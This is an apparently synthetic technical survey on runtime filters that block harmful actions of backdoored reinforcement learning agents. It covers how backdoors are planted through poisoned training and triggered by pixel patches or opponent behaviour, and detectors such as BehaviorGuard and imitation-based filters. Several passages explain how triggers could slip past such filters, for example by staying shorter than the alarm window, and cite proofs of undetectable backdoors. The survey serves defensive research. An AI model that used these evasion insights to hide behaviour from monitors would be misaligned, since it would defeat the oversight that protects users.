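# Runtime filters for the actions of backdoored reinforcement learning agents

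## Backdoored agents and where a runtime filter sits

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for good outcomes. The program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, often an incomplete one, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions, is the policy. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over it is the return. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

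A small grid game called LavaWorld contains all of these parts. It appears in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models. The agent starts in the top-left corner of the grid and must reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of deadly lava crosses the middle, with one safe bridge square. The agent observes only the 7 × 7 block of squares in front of it. The reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, where it equals $1 - 0.9\,t/T$, with $t$ the step of arrival and $T$ the step limit. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent earns a return of 0.82 if it arrives at step 20, 0.55 if it arrives at step 50, and zero if it walks into the lava.

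The TrojAI team then trained agents with a backdoor. For part of the training, they multiplied every number in the observation by one constant, added another, and rewarded the agent for stepping into lava instead of reaching the goal. The resulting agents crossed the bridge on ordinary grids but walked into the lava when the observations were rescaled. Testing such an agent only on ordinary grids would not reveal the backdoor.

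### Two behaviours in one network

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour of this kind, and the trigger is the condition that activates it. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, wrote the backdoored policy as two policies joined by a switch:

$$
\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{normal}}(s) & \text{while the trigger is absent,} \\ \pi_{\text{harmful}}(s) & \text{once the trigger has appeared.} \end{cases}
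$$

Here $s$ is the state, $\pi_{\text{normal}}$ is a competent policy and $\pi_{\text{harmful}}$ damages the user's interests, for instance by losing the game as fast as possible. Most later work on defences uses this formula or a close variant. The formula describes the agent's behaviour, not its implementation. An explicit "if triggered" branch in the code would reveal the attack, so Wang and colleagues trained one network to imitate both policies, which spreads the switch across the network's weights.

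*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) sets out three conditions for a successful backdoor. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy should earn nearly the same return as a normally trained one. With the trigger, its return should fall as far as possible. Finally, a normally trained policy should perform about equally well with or without the trigger, because a pattern that confuses every network would exploit a general weakness of neural networks rather than a planted one.

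*TrojDRL* was the first paper to demonstrate such an attack on deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are deep neural networks. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the game screen. Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, stamped the patch on a few training frames and altered the rewards for those frames. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for attacks that forced the agent to take one chosen action. The agents played about as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly.

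A pixel patch requires the attacker to tamper with what the agent observes. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this is often unrealistic. An attacker can change what another car's camera records by driving a certain way, but cannot make a landmark disappear. They therefore used another agent's behaviour as the trigger. In simulated two-player contests, the opponent performed a short sequence of actions (in their experiments, it stood still), and the victim's winning rate dropped by between 17% and 37% across four games. The victim's network had a memory, so the backdoor stayed active after the opponent returned to normal play.

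Researchers usually call the first family perturbation-based attacks and the second adversarial-agent attacks. A pixel patch corrupts the observation but leaves the underlying game unchanged, so a defender could in principle remove the patch and recover the true observation. When the trigger is an opponent standing still, the observation is already accurate, so the defender has nothing to remove. Some triggers also look ordinary, such as a cross of five lava squares that random placement could produce.

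### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

In most of this work, the attacker is whoever trained the agent. Training is expensive, so users hire a service provider or download a finished policy, and that supplier has full control over training. Kiourti and colleagues also studied a weaker attacker who supplies only the training environment and can alter states and rewards but not the agent's actions. Both attackers must also be able to present the trigger after deployment.

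Mobile networks are one example of such a supply chain. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) considers Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN), a design that splits the radio part of a mobile network into components from different vendors. Small control programs called xApps read network measurements and allocate radio resources on timescales from 10 milliseconds to one second. An operator may buy an xApp whose trained policy is a frozen, proprietary file that the operator can't retrain or inspect.

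Defenders' access to an agent varies widely. The most limited form is black-box access, in which the defender supplies observations and records the agent's actions. Some interfaces also expose the probability of each action, which is more informative than the chosen action alone. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) relies on these probabilities. Access to the network's weights and the activity of individual neurons allows retraining and closer monitoring. A few methods also require the value network, a companion network from training that estimates future reward.

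Many defences need clean episodes, recorded where the defender is confident that no trigger is present. Uddin and colleagues suggest running the xApp in a controlled test cell before it goes live. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) also gives the defender a clean test environment, as well as black-box access to the agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) works without clean data but needs a simulator for trying out possible futures.

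Researchers disagree about how realistic these assumptions are. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *SHINE* that a clean environment can be very hard to build. For a self-driving car, it would mean simulating real roads and traffic, which the user of a policy often cannot do, and attackers could also compromise a simulator from a third party. *Plan2Cleanse* responds that developers of safety-critical systems already test their policies in simulators, and that digital twins (detailed software copies of a physical system) are making this easier. Both points can be true, because a test cell for a radio controller is much easier to build than a trustworthy copy of city traffic. The same defence may therefore be practical for some users but not for others.

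### Inspection before deployment, and retraining

The obvious first step is to examine the agent before using it. The TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, concentrated on inspecting finished models because so many organisations obtain them from outside. Reese and colleagues report two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but it needs reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

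If inspection finds a backdoor, three methods made for reinforcement learning can remove it by training the policy further.

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent to find actions that trigger a suspect agent's backdoor, by rewarding the opponent when the agent loses reward. It then continues training the agent on a mixture of episodes with and without those actions until the agent unlearns the harmful response.

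*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for a small change to the observation that makes the agent's value network predict high reward. If this change makes the actual reward collapse, *BIRD* treats the policy as backdoored. The trigger recovered this way may differ from the real one in shape and size, so *BIRD* then fine-tunes the policy and resets some of its neurons.

*SHINE* starts from failed episodes in the environment where the agent already operates and identifies the time steps and observation features that led to failure. It then retrains the policy to act well when those features appear, while limiting how much its behaviour on clean states can change.

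The requirements of these three methods, next to those of the four runtime defences named above, are as follows.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, *PolicyCleanse* | Games against the agent to find triggers; weights to remove them | Further training |
| Chen and colleagues, *BIRD* | Weights, value network, clean environment | Further training |
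| Yuan and colleagues, *SHINE* | Weights, and the operating environment, clean or not | Further training |
| Uddin and colleagues, *ORAN-DEFEND* | Black-box queries, clean episodes | None |
| Guo and Huang, *PolicyGuard* | Black-box queries, clean environment | None |
| Yu and colleagues, *BehaviorGuard* | Action probabilities, clean episodes | None |
| Chen and colleagues, *Plan2Cleanse* | Black-box queries, simulator | None |

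Many users cannot retrain a backdoored agent. The O-RAN operator with a frozen file cannot adjust the weights, and neither can a customer who reaches a large model through a query interface. Others have access to the weights but lack the computing power or expertise. Even with full access, retraining may not remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor but did not fully remove it, and Reese and colleagues conclude from the whole TrojAI program that removing a trojan without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem. They recommend combining several safeguards, including runtime filtering.

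A filter requires less from the user because it leaves the policy unchanged and is meant to block harmful actions one at a time. The backdoor therefore remains in place, and the filter has to keep working for as long as the agent is in use.

### The filter loop

Most runtime filters follow the same cycle. At step $t$ the filter reads the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the policy proposes. It computes a suspicion score $u_t$, which measures how far this step departs from a model of normal behaviour. It compares the score with a threshold $\tau$, and then either lets the action through or substitutes a replacement action $b_t$:

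$$
\tilde{a}_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } u_t \le \tau, \\ b_t & \text{if } u_t > \tau. \end{cases}
$$

The environment receives only $\tilde{a}_t$. The filter must run before the action takes effect, so its decision cannot depend on how the episode ends. Guo and Huang object to using *SHINE* online because it needs a complete episode before it can identify the suspicious steps.

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues first run the agent without a trigger and record how its action probabilities normally vary. In deployment, they score each step by its distance from that record. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the trigger-free runs. The filter intervenes only after every step in a short window has exceeded the threshold. It then executes, with a set probability, a reference action taken from normal runs.

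The percentile chosen for the threshold largely determines the number of false alarms. If live conditions match the clean recordings, a threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 50 of every 1,000 clean steps. Uddin and colleagues use the 99th percentile, which would flag about 10. Requiring several alarms in a row before intervening reduces false interventions further. With the 95th percentile, a window of three steps and independent alarms, the chance of a false intervention at any given step would be 0.05 cubed, or one in 8,000. The true figure will be higher because neighbouring steps in a game tend to be similar, which makes alarms cluster.

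Waiting also has a drawback, because with a window of three, the first two harmful actions always go through. In the contests that Wang and colleagues studied, most episodes with the backdoored agent lasted between 40 and 100 steps, so a short delay may leave time to recover. In LavaWorld, however, one wrong step at the edge of the lava ends the episode.

Designs intervene at different points in the cycle. *ORAN-DEFEND* cleans each window of measurements before the policy receives it, and separately raises an alarm when the cleaning has removed an unusual amount. *Plan2Cleanse* searches for trigger actions in a simulator before play, then compares the opponent's moves with those it found. If a move matches, it briefly searches for a better action than the one the policy proposed. Both are still runtime filters in the sense used here, because they change what a deployed agent does, step by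 step, without changing its weights.

### AUROC and false alarm rate

Researchers often evaluate these detectors by their false alarm rate and AUROC. The false alarm rate is the share of clean steps, or in some evaluations clean episodes, that a filter flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

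Suppose a detector gives four clean steps the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two triggered steps the scores 0.5 and 0.9. The step at 0.9 scores higher than all four clean steps and the step at 0.5 scores higher than three, so the triggered step ranks higher in seven of the eight possible pairs and the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.4 catches both triggered steps but also flags one of the four clean steps, a false alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm but misses the triggered step at 0.5. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on how the scores rank the steps.

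A filter with a good AUROC may still be unusable, especially when triggers are rare. If 20 of 10,000 steps are triggered, a filter that catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5% will raise 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much return the agent loses when the filter replaces an action needlessly. Evaluations therefore also measure return, for instance through the recovery ratio, which is the share of the lost return that a defence restores.

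A detector's AUROC also depends on what it is ranking. In TrojAI's three reinforcement learning rounds, the detectors reached average AUROCs of 0.989 on 296 agents in a randomised version of LavaWorld, 0.947 on 48 agents in a memory task and 0.950 on 80 agents in a simulated driving task. Those averages exclude detectors that fell short of a quality threshold, so they somewhat overstate overall performance. Guo and Huang report averages of 0.856 for *PolicyGuard* against perturbation-based attacks and 0.859 against adversarial-agent attacks. The TrojAI detectors gave one verdict per agent and had time to examine it, while *PolicyGuard* has to judge single steps as they happen. That task is harder, so the lower figures do not by themselves indicate a worse detector.

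### The test environments

Four groups of environments supply most of the evidence on runtime filters.

Atari games are the oldest of these environments. The agent receives screen images, chooses from a short list of joystick actions, and gets its reward from the game score. Pong and Breakout are used most often. The trigger is normally a small patch on the screen, so perturbation-based attacks are easier to test in these games than on an outdoor camera, where lighting and viewpoint change.

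The competitive games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game has two players, either humanoids with 17 joints or four-legged "ants" with eight, and each action is a set of continuous joint commands. In Run to Goal, the first to reach its finish line wins. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. The backdoor trigger in these games is a sequence of the opponent's movements. Researchers generally report winning rates.

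There are two quite different O-RAN set-ups. Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, use a simulator called mobile-env, in which a policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power, and a malicious phone emits the trigger through its signal measurements. Uddin and colleagues use recorded network data. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as bitrate, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The policy can only maintain the quality of service or degrade it. This controller is so heavily simplified that blocking the degrading action leaves only the one that maintains quality.

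LIBERO is a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *TrustVLA* (2026), a runtime defence for such policies, uses four LIBERO task suites. The robot may have to pick up a black bowl next to a ramekin, place a bottle of ketchup in a basket, or put a bowl on a stove. The most cluttered suite, LIBERO-10, includes a task where the robot must put two items in the same basket. Performance is measured by task success instead of a game score. Robots like these will also receive instructions that nobody tried during testing, and *TMT* (2026) addresses runtime backdoor detection on such unseen tasks.

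## Scoring action probabilities against a clean baseline

A simple model of normal behaviour is a summary of which actions an agent usually takes. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) introduced AD³, a detector that uses such a summary against a different threat, small changes to the observations that mislead an agent with no backdoor. Before deployment, AD³ records how often one action follows another in clean episodes. During play, it records the same frequencies for the current episode and measures their distance from the clean ones. It raises an alarm when the distance stays well above a percentile threshold for a set time. AD³ detected all five attacks in Pong without error, but did less well in Breakout, where attacked episodes often ended before the action frequencies had stabilised.

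The delay arises because each action is only one sample from the distribution of actions the agent might have taken. The action probabilities give that whole distribution at every step, and *BehaviorGuard*, by Yu and colleagues, uses them.

### The drift score

*BehaviorGuard* first needs a baseline. From clean runs it computes, for each action $k$, the mean probability $\mu_k$ that the policy gives to that action and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of that probability. In deployment it reads the current probabilities $p_{t,k}$, converts each into a standardised deviation $d_{t,k}$, and takes half the sum of their squares as the Behavioral Drift Score:

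$$
d_{t,k} = \frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}, \qquad \text{BDS}_t = \frac{d_{t,1}^2 + d_{t,2}^2 + \dots + d_{t,K}^2}{2}
$$

$K$ is the number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each $d_{t,k}$ measures how many standard deviations an action's probability lies from its usual value. Squaring makes large departures count far more than small ones.

For example, an agent might have three actions whose probabilities have clean means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Three possible steps score as follows.

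| Current probabilities | Standardised deviations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −2.7, 0.3, 4.7 | 14.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −5, −2, 14 | 112.5 |

In the last row, the third action contributes 98 of the 112.5 points. The agent normally gives that action a low and steady probability, so a jump to 0.8 puts it 14 standard deviations above the mean. The score therefore rises most when an agent suddenly prefers an action it rarely chooses.

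The threshold for a single step is the 95th percentile of the clean scores, which is at most 30 here. By the definition of the standard deviation, each squared deviation averages 1 over the clean recordings (ignoring $\epsilon$), so clean steps have an average score of $K/2$, or 1.5. If more than 5% of them scored above 30, the average would exceed 1.5. The step at 112.5 therefore exceeds the threshold however the clean scores are distributed, but the step at 14.5 might not.

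### Judging a whole run

The step scores also feed a verdict on whether a run came from a backdoored policy. *BehaviorGuard* collects the scores from the run and estimates their density, meaning how thickly they cluster around each value. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve $\phi$ of width $h$ on each of the $N$ observed scores and averages the curves:

$$
\hat f(u) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi\!\left(\frac{u-\text{BDS}_i}{h}\right)
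$$

A score in a low-density region is unusual. The tail statistic is the share of steps whose scores have a density below a cutoff. Yu and colleagues set the cutoff at the 5th percentile of the densities in clean runs, so about 5% of clean steps fall below it.

The filter then expresses the run's average drift score and its tail statistic as standard deviations above their clean averages, $z_{\text{BDS}}$ and $z_{\text{tail}}$, and combines them:

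$$
\widehat{\text{BDS}} = \frac{z_{\text{BDS}}+z_{\text{tail}}}{\sqrt 2}
$$

Suppose 12% of a run's steps fall in the tail, while clean runs average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Then $z_{\text{tail}}$ is 3.5. If the average drift score is 1.5 standard deviations above the clean average, the combined score is $(3.5 + 1.5)/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5. *BehaviorGuard* flags the policy when the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile of combined scores from clean runs. If those scores followed a standard normal distribution, the threshold would be 1.64.

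The published algorithm estimates the density from the scores of the run under test. A backdoor that stays active for most of the run produces its own dense cluster of scores, so the tail statistic may miss it. Detection then depends on the average drift score.

### The gate and the reference action

The combined score can be computed only after a complete run, so it can't be used to decide what to do at the next step. In the single-agent version, *BehaviorGuard*'s filter uses only the step scores. It counts how many of the last $L$ steps scored above the step threshold. With the default $L = 5$, the filter can replace the agent's action only when all five did, and it then does so with probability $p$, 0.5 by default.

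These defaults leave many harmful actions in place. Suppose a trigger activates the backdoor for 20 steps and the filter marks every one. The gate opens at the fifth mark, so the first four harmful actions run. Each of the other 16 has an even chance of replacement, and eight more should run on average. In total, 12 of the 20 harmful actions are still expected to reach the environment. For an activation of $n$ steps, with $n$ at least $L-1$, the expected number is

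$$
(L-1) + (1-p)(n-L+1).
$$

Even with $p=1$, four harmful actions run. Missed marks let more of them run, because one unmarked step closes the gate until five new marks accumulate. If the filter marks each triggered step independently with 90% probability, the gate is open on only 59% of the last 16 steps, and about 15 of the 20 harmful actions run.

A longer window also makes false openings rarer during clean play. If false alarms were independent, lengthening the window from three to five would lower the chance of a false opening at any given step from one in 8,000 to about one in 3.2 million.

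Yu and colleagues take the replacement from a list that holds, for each time step, the most representative action from clean runs, such as the most frequent one. At step 200 of a live episode, the filter looks up entry 200. If the episode outlasts the list, the filter returns to the first entry. It does not check whether the live game resembles the clean runs at that step.

How well this works depends on how closely episodes repeat. Atari games are unusually repeatable. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that almost all of them start from the same state, and that the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. The paper tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this by remembering the action sequences that scored best. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, while DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, averaged 673.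 The paper also tested both with "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's average fell to 148, while DQN's was 687. In Seaquest, the Brute's average fell from 621 to 81.

Like the Brute's memory, the reference list may give an action that is wrong for the position on the screen. By the time the gate opens, at least four harmful actions have already moved the game away from its recorded course. Clean episodes also vary, and the undefended agent's Breakout scores had a mean of 445 and a standard deviation of 125. The main benefit of the reference action may therefore be to interrupt the backdoor. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report that returns under the standard attacks recovered to roughly clean levels, which is surprising when about half the harmful actions still run. They report no test with random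 actions in place of the reference actions, so it is unknown how much the time index helps. The list would suit a machine that repeats one fixed cycle better than a game with changing opponents.

### Detection results and ablations

Yu and colleagues tested *BehaviorGuard* on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders against three versions of the *TrojDRL* attack. They report AUROCs above 0.90 in all four games and describe this as separating clean policies from backdoored ones. These AUROCs measure how well whole runs are classified, so they can't be compared directly with Guo and Huang's results for *PolicyGuard*, which scores each state-action pair in context. They also don't measure how often the gate opens, because that depends on five marked steps in a row.

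The gate also benefits from how long these attacks last. When Kiourti and colleagues measured the damage done by their backdoors, they put the patch on almost every state, leaving it out only briefly at the beginning and after the agent lost a life so that the agent could restart the game. With a five-step window, the gate has ample time to open during an attack that lasts hundreds of steps, but it might never open if the trigger is shown for only four steps at a time.

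The ablations on the replacement probability and the window length gave fairly predictable results. With $p=0$, the filter never replaces an action, and recovery was limited. Recovery clearly improved with values between 0.25 and 0.5, but above that range the gains shrank and the risk of needless interventions rose. Intermediate window lengths worked best, since short windows caused premature corrections and long ones delayed the response too much. Both settings trade speed against false alarms, so the right values will depend on how quickly a wrong action does lasting harm.

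Mitigation was more consistent against targeted attacks, which force one chosen action, than against untargeted ones. Kiourti and colleagues train an untargeted backdoor by rewarding random actions in triggered states, which pushes the policy towards equal action probabilities. In the three-action example, equal probabilities score 14.5, compared with 112.5 for a strong preference for the rarest action, which may explain why the untargeted backdoor is harder to catch.

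Other changes mattered little. Mitigation did not fail in any of the four games when the trigger was enlarged from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 pixels. Yu and colleagues also varied the quantile that marks the start of the score distribution's tail, from 0.95 to 0.995. The defended Breakout score stayed between 502.5 and 517.8, and the Space Invaders score between 741.2 and 783.2. The main results do not all come from one setting, since the Breakout score of 517.8 matches the 0.97 setting and the other three games match 0.95, but the difference in score is tiny compared with the variation between episodes.

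### Several agents

An agent's action probabilities vary more when other agents share its environment. A change of opponent can alter its behaviour as much as a trigger does. To handle this, Yu and colleagues compute drift scores for each agent separately and then combine them across the team. For competitive games they add a third term, the density change rate. It measures how much the estimated density of the current score differs from that of the previous score, averaged over the run:

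$$
\overline{\Delta} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|\hat f(\text{BDS}_t)-\hat f(\text{BDS}_{t-1})\right|
$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run. A backdoor activation should cause an abrupt jump between common and uncommon scores, even when the scores are not extreme. The final score is a weighted sum of the three terms, each standardised against clean runs.

Yu and colleagues tested the new term on three of the two-player contests, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered episodes in each. The last three columns show the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of triggered episodes caught when 1% of clean episodes raise a false alarm.

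| Contest | All three terms | Without density change | Density change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.98 (92%) | 0.84 (52%) | 0.93 (78%) |
| Sumo | 0.96 (88%) | 0.80 (45%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.97 (90%) | 0.82 (50%) | 0.92 (75%) |

The density change term outperformed the original two terms in every contest, and combining all three was better still. The difference is largest at low false alarm rates. In You Shall Not Pass, at a false alarm rate of 1%, the original terms missed almost half of the triggered episodes, while the full score missed 8%. The density change term also improved the intervention, as the triggered agent won 50.2% of its games with the full method and 34.0% without the term.

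The drift score requires a finite list of actions with a probability for each, but the players in these contests send continuous commands to their joints. The published formulas do not cover continuous actions, and Yu and colleagues leave that extension of their drift constraint for future work. It is therefore unclear exactly what the score measured here.

Which agents the gate corrects also depends on the setting. In a contest, it corrects only the protected agent, since the defender has no reason to help the opponent. In a cooperative team, one compromised agent can ruin everyone's coordination, so a team-wide alarm opens the gate for every member, and each member's action is equally likely to be replaced. The gate may therefore replace good actions by healthy agents, and the reference actions help only if the team's recorded plan still fits the situation.

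### Whether a dormant backdoor leaves traces

Yu and colleagues also claim that backdoored policies leave detectable traces even when no trigger is present. They reason that a policy must bias its action probabilities for the backdoor to activate reliably, and that some of this bias remains on ordinary inputs. In Breakout, the drift scores of a clean policy were tightly clustered, while those of three backdoored policies were more spread out, with heavier tails. The pattern was reversed in Sumo, where the clean policy's scores varied widely because its opponent kept changing, while the backdoored policies' scores were abnormally concentrated.

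To use this signature, a defender must know how widely a clean policy's scores would spread in the same environment. Trigger-free runs of the suspect agent can't show this, because they already include any trace of the backdoor. A separately trained clean policy could, but a defender who had one could simply deploy it. The runtime filter doesn't depend on this signature. It only requires the agent to behave differently when triggered than it did during calibration, which is a much weaker condition.

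The Sumo comparison may also reflect how the attackers trained the agent. Wang and colleagues trained their backdoored policy by imitation rather than ordinary reinforcement learning, and imitation alone could make a policy's action probabilities more uniform. A clean policy trained by the same imitation method would be a useful control.

The claim cannot hold for every model, at least in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any such model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish it from the original. For certain training methods, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. These proofs do not directly cover reinforcement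 learning, but a policy network also maps inputs to outputs, so it would be risky to assume that every backdoored policy can be detected before it is triggered. Such a backdoor could still alter the action probabilities once triggered, and a runtime filter might catch it then.

### Rare but correct actions

The drift score's baseline has one mean and one standard deviation per action, regardless of what the agent is observing, so a rare action can score high even when it is correct. In some Atari games, an agent that has just lost a life must take a particular action to start over, which it may rarely use otherwise. Emergency braking in a car would pose the same problem, with more at stake.

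The drift score can also miss a harmful action. A LavaWorld agent moves forward on many of its steps, so its action probabilities may look ordinary when it walks into the lava. The action is harmful only because of the square in front of the agent, and the drift score contains no information about that square.

An extreme case shows how both errors arise. Suppose a policy gives probability 1 to a single action in each state. In clean play it chooses action A in 60% of states, B in 30% and C in 10%. Under the formula, steps with A score 0.6, those with B score 2.0 and those with C score 5.5. Since C accounts for 10% of clean steps, the 95th-percentile threshold is also 5.5. No step can exceed it, so a backdoor that forces C at every step would never raise an alarm. Now suppose clean play uses C in only 4% of states and B in 36%. The threshold drops to the score for B, about 1.7, and every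 use of C raises an alarm, including the correct ones. For a policy this certain, the score measures only how rare an action is. Real policies usually spread their probabilities more, which gives the filter more information, but the example shows why a good AUROC in one game may not carry over to another.

The five-step window limits the harm from isolated false alarms, but not from longer periods when the agent has to act unusually, for example against a new opponent. During such a period, the filter could replace up to half of the agent's correct actions with entries from an outdated list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration.

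Making the baseline depend on the current observation addresses the problem directly. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent's normal action distribution depends on the state and changes over time, so standard statistical tests against a fixed distribution do not apply. In their method, each member of a team trains a recurrent network, one with a memory of earlier inputs, to predict a teammate's action probabilities from its own observations. It then scores the action $a$ that the teammate takes by

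$$
\log\frac{\hat p_t(a)}{\max_{a'}\hat p_t(a')}
$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the predicted distribution, and averages the result over a window of recent steps. The score is zero when the teammate takes the action predicted as most likely and negative otherwise. If the situation calls for the third action in the earlier example, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8, taking it scores a perfect zero. The drift score for the same probabilities was 112.5.

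In four cooperative scenarios, Kazari and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.979 and 1 when an attacker took over an agent's actions, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker corrupted its observations. Neither attack was a backdoor, so these results do not measure how well the method would detect one. The method also takes more work to set up than *BehaviorGuard*, because every agent must train a separate predictor for each teammate, whereas *BehaviorGuard* needs only two numbers per action for its drift score.

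## Surrogate policies that imitate normal behaviour

Kazari and colleagues train predictors to judge one agent from its teammates' observations. A defender with a single agent can apply the same idea by training a second network to predict the suspect agent's actions from that agent's own observations. This method, called behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning on recorded decisions and produces a working copy of the policy. The filter can use the copy to judge each action in context, which the drift score cannot do, and to supply the replacement action.

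### The imitation filter

The filter works as follows.

1. Run the suspect agent in clean episodes and record each observation $o$ with the action $a$ that the agent took.
2. Train a network with new, random weights to predict the recorded actions. The usual loss is the average of $-\log q(a \mid o)$, where $q(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the copy gives to the recorded action.
3. Hold back some clean episodes, measure how far the copy and the suspect disagree on them, and set a threshold $\tau$.
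4. In deployment, give both networks the current observation $o_t$. Score the suspect's action $a_t$ by how much less likely it is than the copy's favourite:

$$
u_t = \log\frac{\max_{a} q(a \mid o_t)}{q(a_t \mid o_t)}
$$

5. If $u_t \le \tau$, execute the suspect's action. Otherwise, execute the copy's favourite.

This is Kazari and colleagues' single-step score with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a more suspicious action. If the copy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, their scores are 0, 1.7 and 2.8. With $\tau = 2$, the filter would replace only the third.

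The threshold $\tau$ must be above zero for the suspect policy to affect which actions are taken. At $\tau = 0$, the filter accepts the suspect's action only when the copy would choose the same one, and otherwise runs the copy's action. This is equivalent to deploying the copy alone, which may be the right decision if the copy earns nearly the same return, because removing the suspect also removes the backdoor. A filter makes sense when the copy is good enough to recognise a wildly wrong action but not good enough to replace the suspect.

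The copy starts from random weights, and clean recordings contain no examples linking the trigger to the harmful actions, so nothing in its training teaches it that link. The copy may still make mistakes when the trigger appears, since neural networks can respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, but these mistakes would match the attacker's chosen action only by chance. *TrojDRL* states that a trigger should barely affect normally trained policies, and a trigger that meets this condition probably won't disturb the copy much either. A motionless opponent is a harder trigger to handle than a patch of pixels, because the recordings may not show how to play against one.

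This protection fails if the recordings contain triggers. The copy then learns the harmful response as normal behaviour and chooses the same action as the suspect policy when a trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only a tiny share of training states, so slight contamination of the recordings might be enough too, though the amount may differ for cloning.

A copy that starts from the suspect's weights also keeps the backdoor. It already matches the suspect on every clean recording, so training has no error to correct. *TMT* starts its student network from the backdoored one, but it also trains the student to respond to each triggered observation with the action for the matching clean observation. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't train the copy this way.

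### When learning yields a detector

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a game between an attacker and a defender to work out when this kind of comparison can succeed.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and a normal function $f$ from a class $F$. Each function in the class labels every input 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from $D$ fixes the trigger $x^*$.
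3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

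The trigger has to be random, because otherwise the attacker can hide the backdoor completely. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would see a function that outputs 1 at one input and a test input that is almost certainly a different one, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

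How well a defender can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than $c$ metres", one for each value of $c$, have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single distance either way, but no rule labels the longer of two distances "brake" and the shorter "don't brake". Rules with both a lower and an upper limit on the distance have a VC dimension of 2.

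With unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),
$$

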